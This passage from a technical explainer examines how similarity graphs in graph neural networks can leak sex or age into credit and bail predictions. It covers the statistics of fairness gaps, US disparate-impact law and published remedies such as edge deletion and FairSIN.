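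The arm without edges guards against this mistake. If the gap is 6 points without edges and 7 points with the split graph, the graph accounts for only 1 point.

It also helps to predict sex from C, from G and from both together, and to compare the balanced error rates. If adding G to C doesn't improve the best prediction, the edges can't add information about sex either, since they reveal no more than G does. The gap may still widen when the lender adds the edges, because averaging may have amplified a difference already present in C, or because the GNN may have become better at predicting repayment, and repayment can itself differ between women and men.

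### Graphs that do nothing

A small gap is reassuring only if the classifier uses the edges and makes useful predictions. The gap will also be small if the network barely distinguishes between people, as is the case for untrained networks and some early-stopped ones. Every report of a gap should therefore include the classifier's accuracy, AUC and approval rate.

If the edges change neither the accuracy nor the gap, C may be unrelated to G. The result then applies only to that choice of C, and a lender that later adds a column related to G, such as savings, would have to repeat the test.

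The test can also understate an effect when some people have no neighbours. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* scores a prediction by comparing it with those of similar people, so someone whose only neighbour is themselves gets a perfect score. The paper warns against reading this as fairness and reports the share of isolated people. That share should be reported with ΔSP too. If 40% of each group have no neighbours, as can happen in a threshold graph, and the edges widen the gap by 5 points among everyone else, the measured effect is only 3 points. It would grow if the lender loosened the threshold.

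### Lucky splits

Suppose the edges have no effect, but chance gives the measured effect a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors are independent, an experimenter who tries 20 feature splits and reports only the most striking one will report an effect of 7 or 8 points on average. To avoid this, the experimenter can fix the rule for choosing splits in advance and report the results of all of them, including those in which the effect changes sign.

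*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) found such changes of sign in classifiers trained on samples of different sizes to predict people's occupations. For surgeons, the difference between women's and men's true positive rates usually had the same sign, but some samples reversed it. Results were especially unstable with samples of 10,000 and 20,000. With 10,000, the classifier labelled only 41 people in the test set as surgeons.

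Repeating the experiment over 50 feature splits shows how much the results vary with the choice of columns. But all 50 experiments use the same table, so an unusual group of women in it affects them all, and dividing the spread by √50 would give a standard error for the average that is much too small. Reporting the variation between feature splits separately from the variation between training and test sets is also useful. If the results vary just as much between training and test sets, the experiment hasn't shown that the choice of columns matters.

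### How precise is a gap on German?

Suppose an experimenter holds out 250 of the 1,000 German clients, and 69% of them are men. That makes 173 men and 77 women. If the classifier approves a share $p_0$ of the $n_0$ men and $p_1$ of the $n_1$ women, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}}.$$

With an approval rate of 70% in both groups, this gives

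$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{173}+\tfrac{1}{77}\right)} = 0.063,$$

or about 6 points. The women contribute more than two-thirds of the variance because there are so few of them.

The usual 95% interval, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees* (2024) uses it for statistical parity. On the German dataset, a measured gap of 10 points would have an interval from about −2 to 22 points, which includes zero. The test set would need about 1,600 people for a 5-point gap to be twice its standard error, which is more than the whole dataset contains. Cross-validation reduces the standard error to about 3 points.

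The equal opportunity gap is less precise because it uses only people whose true label is positive. The table below shows the results of the same formula for a held-out quarter of each benchmark, using a hypothetical classifier that predicts positive labels as often as they occur and correctly identifies 80% of the people in each group whose true label is positive.

| | Held-out people in the two groups | Standard error of ΔSP | Standard error of ΔEO |
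|---|---|---|---|
| German | 173 and 77 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Bail | 2,329 and 2,390 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Credit | 6,829 and 671 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Credit's ΔSP is less precise than Bail's, even though Credit has more held-out people, because only 671 of them are in the smaller group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues that broad representation matters at least as much in the test set as in the training set. In its case study of juvenile reoffending, some groups were too small to support confident statements about fairness or unfairness.

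These intervals are unreliable for very small groups, such as women under 25 in one German test set. If the classifier approves all eight members of a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero for the group's approval rate. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the people in the test set, also gives zero because every resample of the group contains only approvals. Yet a true approval rate of 70% would produce eight approvals out of eight about 6% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples and proposes a test that adapts to group size.

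### Test people in the training graph

Unlike the classifier in an ordinary machine-learning experiment, a GCN often uses the test people's features during training. In the transductive setting, which *Graph Representation Learning and Its Applications to Integer-valued Parameter Estimation* (2026) describes, one graph contains everybody. Training uses only the training people's labels, but the test people's features enter their neighbours' averages. In the inductive setting, the test people and their edges are absent until training ends. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024) gives the example of training on a network of co-authors from 2000–2004 and testing on a separate one from 2005–2007.

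Including the test nodes in the training graph can greatly raise or lower accuracy. *Same Graph Cross-Task Transfer in GNNs* (2026) found lower performance in the inductive setting, which leaves them out, on all its datasets. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) found higher performance in that setting when detecting Bitcoin fraud. A GraphSAGE network trained only on earlier transactions had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.29 when the training graph also included the later transactions used for testing. The paper attributes the drop to edges between the two periods, which would have mixed later, changed features into the training data. But the public Elliptic dataset, which has the same number of transactions, has no edges between time periods. If the paper used that dataset, the drop must have another cause.

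A more serious kind of leakage gives the classifier information about the test labels. *Towards a more inductive world for drug repurposing approaches* (2023) studies classifiers that predict which drugs act on which proteins. If researchers summarise the network of known interactions before hiding the test interactions, the summaries already reflect what the classifier is supposed to predict. A similarity graph built only from G can't leak test labels this way unless the experimenter used everyone's labels to choose the columns or the number of neighbours. Repeated records are another risk. The Alzheimer's data contain about three scans per patient, so all of a patient's scans should go into either the training set or the test set.

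Building the graph from only the people in the training set removes these problems, but the experiment then measures how a finished classifier treats newcomers. An experiment with everyone in one graph instead measures how the classifier treats members of a fixed pool, such as a bank's existing customers.

The newcomers still need neighbours, and one option is to link each of them separately to the most similar training people, as a lender might compare a new applicant with past borrowers. Once training is over, each newcomer's prediction then depends only on their own record and a fixed graph, which also suits the standard-error formula because it assumes independent predictions. In a shared graph, test people can influence one another's predictions, so the formula may understate the uncertainty.

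*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* instead builds a separate graph within each data split, using the same settings. On a threshold graph, this leaves clients with fewer neighbours. German clients average 44 neighbours in the full graph but would average about 11 in a graph of 250 test clients. In the simplified calculation of how averaging sharpens a group difference, the multiplier would fall from about 3.5 to 1.8. The gap could therefore shrink just because the test graph is smaller.

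### Why ΔSP and ΔEO can disagree

Let $\pi_g$ be the share of group *g* whose true label is positive, $t_g$ the group's true positive rate and $f_g$ its false positive rate. The group's approval rate is then

$$a_g = \pi_g t_g + (1-\pi_g) f_g.$$

If both groups have the same *t* and *f*, ΔEO is zero, but ΔSP is the difference between the groups' positive-label rates multiplied by *t* − *f*, as in the Bail comparison. By Sasaki's counts, 78.4% of one age group in Credit and 72.8% of the other have a positive label, so a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 5.6 points.

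In a feature-split test, a graph can raise ΔSP simply by improving the predictions. On German, where the labels differ by 7.5 points, raising *t* − *f* from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase ΔSP from about 2 to 5 points without creating an equal opportunity gap. An experimenter who looked only at ΔSP might mistake the increase for leakage.

Equal approval rates create the opposite problem. Suppose a lender approves 70% of German men and 70% of German women, and 45% of the bad risks in each group. Given the share of good risks in each group, it must then approve about 80% of the men who would repay and 84% of the women who would. ΔSP is zero, but ΔEO is about 4 points.

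ΔEO also measures more than leakage. Suppose applicants come in two types, one with an 80% chance of repaying and the other with a 40% chance. The safer type makes up 70% of men and 50% of women, and the lender approves all applicants of that type and no others. Within each type, women and men repay equally often, and the lender treats them identically. Yet it approves 82% of the men who would repay and 67% of the women who would. A graph that helps the lender tell the two types apart would therefore widen both gaps, even if it added no information about sex beyond what the type reveals.

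Reporting $t_g$ and $f_g$ for each group in every arm makes these cases easier to recognise. In the last example, comparing repayment rates among women and men with the same score would also show that a given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment for both.

### When is a gap unlawful?

Suppose an experiment passes all these checks and shows that edges drawn from income and job tenure widen the gap in approvals by 5 points, so the graph contributes to a disparity. Whether the disparity is justified depends on what the edges achieve, such as whether they help the lender recognise people who will repay. Its legality depends on the statute and, in the United States, increasingly on the state.

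Disparate-impact claims have always required more than a gap in outcomes between groups. The Supreme Court has described them as challenges to practices that disproportionately harm minorities and have no legitimate rationale. The Court has accepted such claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, and under the Fair Housing Act. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, notes that the Fair Housing Act also covers home financing. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending in general, allows disparate-impact claims.

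Federal agencies have retreated from the disparate-impact doctrine since a 2025 executive order told them to give such cases low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's lending regulations had long recognised disparate impact, but its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect in July 2026, provides that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. In August, the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* announced that the commission would no longer pursue such claims in any context. The commission argues that fear of liability pushes businesses into making decisions by race. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two non-profit groups are challenging the lending rule in a federal court in Massachusetts.

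The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government on legal questions, concluded in June that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's interpretation of disparate impact is unconstitutional. The opinion also covers the commission's hiring guidelines, the source of the 80% rule. By October, the commission had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

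A feature split could still provide evidence under the opinion's narrower reading. According to the Justice Department, plaintiffs must show that a specific practice caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce them. Comparing the split graph with the arm without edges isolates the graph's effect, which addresses the first requirement. If the arm without edges is equally accurate and has a smaller gap, it is a candidate for the alternative.

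Several states have responded by reaffirming the doctrine. In the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states maintain that unjustified disparate impact remains unlawful and that federal agencies can't rewrite laws passed by Congress. The FTC's statement says that it does not override state law. New Jersey, which is not among the 14, has gone further by adopting its Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), in force since December 2025. According to the state's announcement, published by Insider NJ as *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules*, the rules explain how liability applies to employers' use of AI and other automated tools.

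*Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the state's rules, arguing that they push lenders towards race-conscious choices. A similar objection applies to the cleaned graph, because subtracting group averages from income can give a woman and a man with identical records different neighbours because of their sex. This affects nobody's loan in an experiment on past data, but a lender that used the cleaned graph for real decisions could face a claim of intentional discrimination, which the federal agencies say they will still pursue.

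## Can a graph be built so that it carries less of the sensitive attribute?

An analyst can make a similarity graph less segregated at any stage, from choosing the columns to editing the finished edges, but whether this makes the predictions fairer is less certain. On computed graphs, much of the published improvement in fairness comes from parts of the methods other than the changes to the graph. A graph with chance-level homophily can also still leak the sensitive attribute through proxies.

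### Changing the columns that define similarity

The simplest early remedy is to drop the strongest proxies from the graph features. When many weak proxies add up, dropping each one helps only a little. In the example of nine equally weak columns, dropping five lowers *h* only from 0.90 to 0.78.

Reducing the weight of proxies in the distance helps even less when the table has very many rows. As a nearest-neighbour graph grows, neighbours become nearly identical in every column with nonzero weight, so halving the weight of income doesn't change the limiting *h*. Lower weights can help when the table has fewer rows and many columns, because even the closest people then differ noticeably.

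The projection in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* instead removes the combinations of columns that separate the groups' typical records. Among the five loan applicants, men average 1.25 more than women in scaled income and 1.875 more in scaled years, a ratio of 2 to 3. Removing that direction leaves one number per person, proportional to three times scaled income minus twice scaled years. Ana scores −3, Carl −1.5, Beth 1, Ed 1.5 and Dora 2, so women and men both average zero. Linking each person to the two nearest others gives the same six edges as subtracting group averages did, and only two of those edges join people of the same sex.

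The projection applies the same formula to everyone, unlike subtracting group averages. A woman and a man with identical records therefore get the same neighbours, and the lender doesn't need to know a new applicant's sex. In the nine-column example, the projection would lower *h* to 0.50 because the groups differ only in their averages. Real groups can also differ in spread, and those differences can remain after either method.

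### Changing the linking rule

Switching between linking rules that don't use the sensitive attribute, such as from ordinary to mutual kNN, hardly changed the fairness of predictions in de Oliveira and Berton's experiment. *Incorporating Fairness in Neighborhood Graphs for Fair Spectral Clustering* uses the attribute directly, requiring each person's kNN or threshold neighbourhood to represent every group adequately. The analyst can tune how strict this requirement is. The method is for clustering, so the paper doesn't show how it would affect a classifier's predictions.

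The savings-account example suggests that the leak could persist even if each applicant's neighbours are balanced by sex. Suppose the lender links each applicant to the 14 most similar women and the 14 most similar men. Half of the neighbours then share the applicant's sex, which is the chance level, but they still come from the applicant's own pay band. In the low band, 40% of women and 10% of men have an account, so about 25% of an applicant's neighbours have one. In the high band, about 75% do. With ordinary neighbours, the shares were 34% and 66%, so balancing makes the pay band easier to infer. Guesses about sex based on the pay band are then right 80% of the time instead of 78%.

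*Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* (2022) adds and removes edges, and treats a neighbourhood divided evenly between the groups as the fairest. An even split creates a different problem when the groups differ in size. In Credit, about 9% of customers are 25 or under. These customers would have to fill half the places on neighbour lists, so each would appear on about ten times as many lists as an older customer. A GCN could then predict age from the number of neighbours. Quotas that match each group's share of the dataset would avoid this.

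Another option is to link people for reasons other than similar records. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) combines a kNN graph, built without the protected columns, with a second graph that links people who are equally deserving. A lender might link two applicants who managed their debts equally well on very different incomes. But someone has to judge who is equally deserving, and those judgements could be biased.

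### Learning the graph under a fairness constraint

An analyst can solve for the edge weights instead of setting them by a fixed linking rule, with a limit on segregation as one of the conditions. *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* (Navarro, Buciulea and colleagues, 2025) does this for data with many observations per node, such as the daily share returns of companies.

They assume that the observations arise when random noise spreads along the edges of an unknown graph. Let *W* be the matrix of edge weights and Σ the covariance matrix of the observations. Under this assumption, the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, so Σ*W* = *W*Σ. Many graphs satisfy this equation, and Navarro and colleagues look for the sparsest. In practice they minimise the total edge weight, subject to

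$$\lVert \hat\Sigma W - W\hat\Sigma \rVert_F \le \epsilon, \qquad R(W) \le \tau^2.$$

The first condition allows for error in the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$. The second limits the bias of the graph, *R*, to a level the analyst chooses. Each node's weights must also add up to at least 1, which rules out an empty graph.

With two groups, their group-level penalty is

$$R_G = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w_{00}-w_{01})^2 + (w_{11}-w_{01})^2\right],$$

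where $w_{00}$ and $w_{11}$ are the average weights over all pairs within each group, $w_{01}$ is the average over all cross-group pairs, and a missing edge counts as zero. In the loan applicants' kNN graph, all three pairs of women and the one pair of men have an edge, but only two of the six mixed pairs do. The penalty is therefore (1 − 1/3)² = 0.44. For the graph drawn after the projection, it is 0.22. Because the penalty uses averages over pairs, it needs no correction for group sizes, unlike *h*.

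The group-level penalty can be zero even if half of the women have only female neighbours and the other half only male ones. A stricter version, $R_N$, is the squared difference between a node's average weight to one group and its average weight to the other, averaged over all nodes.

Navarro and colleagues prove that the constraint need not make the estimated graph less accurate. If the true graph already meets the limit, their error bound is the same as without the constraint. If it doesn't, some error is unavoidable. For two groups, the total error in the weights is at least

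$$\frac{N_{\min}}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\sqrt{R_G(W^*)}-\tau\right),$$

where $W^*$ is the true graph and $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group.

Their simulations show the same pattern. They varied the share of cross-group edges from 20% to 80% in graphs of 40 nodes. At 50%, the versions with the group-level penalty were about as accurate as the unconstrained method. Towards either extreme, these versions were less accurate but also less biased. In another simulation, the true graph is fair but the data are biased, which is closer to a lender's situation. As the bias in the data grew, the unconstrained method lost the most accuracy and fairness. Rebalancing its edge weights afterwards reduced the bias, but with a larger loss of accuracy.

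They also used the estimated graphs to decide when to invest in S&P 500 companies, with industry sectors as the groups. Investing with the constrained graphs earned the most, but each method used the threshold that gave it the highest final value in hindsight. None of the experiments measures ΔSP for a classifier.

The method would be hard to apply to a table of people. Credit has 13 columns and 30,000 customers, so treating the columns as observations would give a 30,000 × 30,000 covariance matrix of rank at most 13. A huge number of graphs would fit that matrix equally well, and a condition of the accuracy theorem would not hold. There is also no true graph to recover, since a similarity graph is useful only if it improves predictions. The penalties are easier to reuse, because an analyst can compute them for any graph.

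### Deleting edges from a finished graph

Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues start with an existing graph and train a GraphSAGE network to predict everyone's label. They then delete every edge between two people who belong to the same sensitive group but have different predicted labels.

No other type of edge serves both of their aims, which are to lower sensitive homophily and raise label homophily. Suppose a graph has *m* edges, of which $N_s$ join people from the same sensitive group and $N_c$ join people with the same label. Deleting *K* edges of the chosen type changes the two shares to

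$$\frac{N_s-K}{m-K} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{N_c}{m-K}.$$

If the deleted edges all join people in the same group with different labels, sensitive homophily can only fall and label homophily can only rise. Deleting cross-group edges would raise sensitive homophily, and deleting edges between people with the same label would lower label homophily.

The proof assumes the labels are correct, but the method uses the first network's predictions. Suppose that network predicts that Ana and Beth will default and that the other three applicants will repay. The method deletes Ana–Dora and Beth–Dora, which lowers *h* from 0.67 to 0.50 and cuts Ana and Beth off from Dora, the only woman predicted to repay. If the prediction for Beth was wrong, her edge to Dora might have corrected it.

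Such mistakes seem to be common on the German dataset. Sensitive homophily fell from 0.80 to 0.74, which implies that the method deleted about 23% of the edges. If all of the deleted edges had joined people with different true labels, label homophily would have risen from 0.59 to about 0.77. It rose only to 0.62, so about half of them joined people with the same true label.

The complete method combines this deletion with CAF, an earlier method that divides each person's internal representation into one part for predicting the label and one for the sensitive attribute. Two new training penalties sharpen this division. The table gives ΔSP with and without each component.

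| ΔSP | German | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 7.08 | 6.68 | 6.36 |
| CAF | 4.46 | 6.39 | 4.95 |
| CAF with deletion | 6.84 | 5.54 | 3.55 |
| CAF with new penalties | 5.35 | 5.13 | 6.91 |
| CAF with both | 2.86 | 5.64 | 2.93 |

On German, the complete method has a gap of 2.86 points, much smaller than GraphSAGE's 7.08, though an ordinary GCN in the same study had a gap of only 3.71. The deletion reduced the gap by 2.5 points with the new penalties and increased it by 2.4 without them. With so few clients, either change could be due to chance. The results on Bail are also mixed, which is less surprising because its edges were barely segregated to begin with.

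The best evidence for deletion comes from Credit, where the gap fell in both comparisons. But on the same dataset, Qian and colleagues made a similar edit, deleting edges only among customers over 25, and the equal opportunity gap widened. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues edit both groups' edges, but most same-group edges on Credit join older customers. So whether deletion helps may depend on how much each group's predictions improve, which the two homophily figures don't measure.

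### Weakening edges instead

*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* keeps the graph but weakens some same-group edges while the network trains. A same-group edge qualifies if it belongs to a triangle or if a person at either end is well connected, with the cut-off for "well connected" set between the 40th and 60th percentiles. On a similarity graph, nearly every same-group edge probably qualifies. Each time the network averages over neighbours, it has a 10% to 30% chance of ignoring a qualifying edge and otherwise multiplies the edge's weight by 0.7 to 0.9. If every same-sex edge on German qualified, this would lower the weighted homophily from 0.80 to between 0.66 and 0.76.

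Training also penalizes the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Removing one component at a time shows which ones matter. Income is a similarity graph of 14,821 people from census data, with race as the sensitive attribute, and NBA is the graph of basketball players.

| ΔSP | German | Credit | Income | NBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 6.45 | 3.45 | 14.68 | 9.50 |
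| Full method | 3.12 | 1.48 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Without the filter | 1.74 | 1.06 | 2.88 | 9.20 |
| Filtering random edges | 2.12 | 1.18 | 3.25 | 7.43 |
| Without the penalty | 4.47 | 8.91 | 21.84 | 6.54 |

On all three computed graphs, the gap is slightly smaller without the filter, and filtering random edges works at least as well as filtering the selected ones. The improvement therefore comes from the penalty. The filter seems to help on NBA, where the edges are observed, but that test set has only about 100 players.

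### Does removing edges discard useful information?

An edge that joins two women may also join two people with similar repayment prospects. Kariotakis and Konar (2026) object in *FairProp* that changing edges to correct one kind of information also disturbs the other, with no explicit control over the trade-off. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) object similarly in *FairSIN* to deleting edges and hiding features, and instead add information from neighbours in the other group.

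They train a small network to predict, from a person's own features *x*, the average features of that person's other-group neighbours. They then replace *x* with

$$\tilde{x} = x + \delta\,\mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

If a feature averages +μ in one group and −μ in the other, and the added term has the opposite group's average, the difference between the groups is multiplied by 1 − δ. It disappears at δ = 1 and reverses above 1. Predicting the neighbours' average also works for people who have no neighbours in the other group. They make up 46,134 of the 66,569 people in one Pokec friendship graph, but only 32 of the 18,876 in Bail.

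The reply to the objection is only partly convincing. Once the small network is trained, $\tilde{x}$ depends only on *x*, so it can't contain more information about a particular person than *x* did. It can only present the same information in a form that separates the groups less. A similarity graph also links people with similar records, so adding the features of a person's other-group neighbours may largely repeat the person's own.

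The full version of FairSIN makes this adjustment at every layer and trains the GNN against a second network that tries to guess the sensitive attribute. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that only gives cross-group edges more weight. These are the results on Bail:

| Bail | GCN, accuracy | GCN, ΔSP | GraphSAGE, accuracy | GraphSAGE, ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.55 | 6.85 | 88.13 | 1.13 |
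| Heavier cross-group edges | 85.57 | 6.57 | 88.79 | 3.97 |
| Adjusted features | 87.61 | 5.54 | 88.51 | 0.67 |
| Full FairSIN | 87.67 | 4.56 | 88.74 | 0.58 |

Changing the edge weights did little to reduce the GCN's gap, lowered its accuracy by two points and widened GraphSAGE's gap. Adjusting the features worked better and preserved accuracy. For the GCN, the full version of this adjustment also reduced ΔEO from 5.26 to 2.79, so its effect was not limited to offsetting the difference in the labels.

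FairSIN's small gaps are less reassuring on Credit, where Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *FairGSE* that it gave a positive prediction to almost everyone with a negative label, a false positive rate close to 100%. Their method learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each existing edge, favouring a graph with more connections between groups and more even numbers of neighbours. They report false positive rates 39% lower than those of earlier fairness methods, with comparable gaps. Their theoretical bound on ΔSP is too loose to be a useful guarantee, because its formula can never give less than about 93 points on Credit and always gives more than 100 on German and Bail.

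### Who has to disclose the sensitive attribute?

All of these methods except linking people by judgements of merit use the sensitive attribute at some point, but they differ in whose attribute values they need.

| Remedy | Whose sensitive attribute it needs |
|---|---|
| Projecting the columns | a training sample's |
| Subtracting group averages | everyone's, including newcomers' |
| Group quotas for neighbours | that of everyone who could become a neighbour |
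| Estimating a fair graph | that of everyone in the graph |
| Deleting edges | that of everyone in the graph, plus predicted labels |
| Filtering edges during training | that of everyone in the training graph |
| Giving cross-group edges more weight | that of everyone in the graph |
| FairSIN's adjusted features | that of the people in the training graph |

A lender that may collect the attribute from a few volunteers could therefore use the projection, but not edge deletion. A lender with no demographic data would have to infer the attribute first, and any wrong guesses would affect which edges it changed.

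### Using no graph

The simplest remedy is to drop the graph. On the German, Bail and Credit datasets, Qian and colleagues' MLP predicted about as well as, or better than, their GCN, so a lender with similar data might predict just as well without a graph.

Studies of remedies often omit this option. Neither *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* nor Yang and colleagues compare their methods with an MLP. Kariotakis and Konar leave the edges unchanged and move the groups' average representations closer together after each round of averaging. On Bail, this reduced ΔSP from 18.4 to 3.5 points, while accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 66.8%. Qian and colleagues' MLP reached 88% accuracy on the same dataset with a gap below one point. The two studies trained their networks differently, but someone choosing between these results would have little reason to keep the graph. Kariotakis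 and Konar's results on Credit are more favourable, with ΔSP falling from 3.5 to 0.4 points at about 81% accuracy.

Dropping observed edges can reduce accuracy much more, as the 28-point gain from using the edges in Qian and colleagues' Twitter graph of athletes suggests. A bank that can see payments between its customers might face a similar loss, and would have more reason to repair the graph. Computed edges may also be worth repairing when labels are scarce.

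### Judging a remedy with a feature split

None of these studies tests its remedy with a feature split, so a remaining gap on the computed graphs could come from overlapping columns rather than from the edges.

An experimenter could test a remedy by applying it to the split graph and leaving the classifier features unchanged. In the invented example, ΔSP was 2 points without edges and 7 with the split graph. If the remedy lowered it to 4, it would have removed 3 of the 5 points that the graph added. The classifier should also predict better with the repaired graph than with no graph, or there would be no reason to keep the graph.

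Deleting edges changes the gap partly by making neighbour averages noisier. The comparison therefore needs a control graph that has lost the same number of edges at random, like the random filter in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*. Any extra training penalty should apply in every condition or in none. FairSIN's adjusted features should also be tested without edges, because the adjustment could narrow the gap even if the classifier never averaged over neighbours.

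The experimenter should also try to predict the sensitive attribute from the repaired graph. If a method deletes edges only between people of the same sex, men and women may lose different numbers of neighbours, and a GCN could learn to infer sex from that difference.
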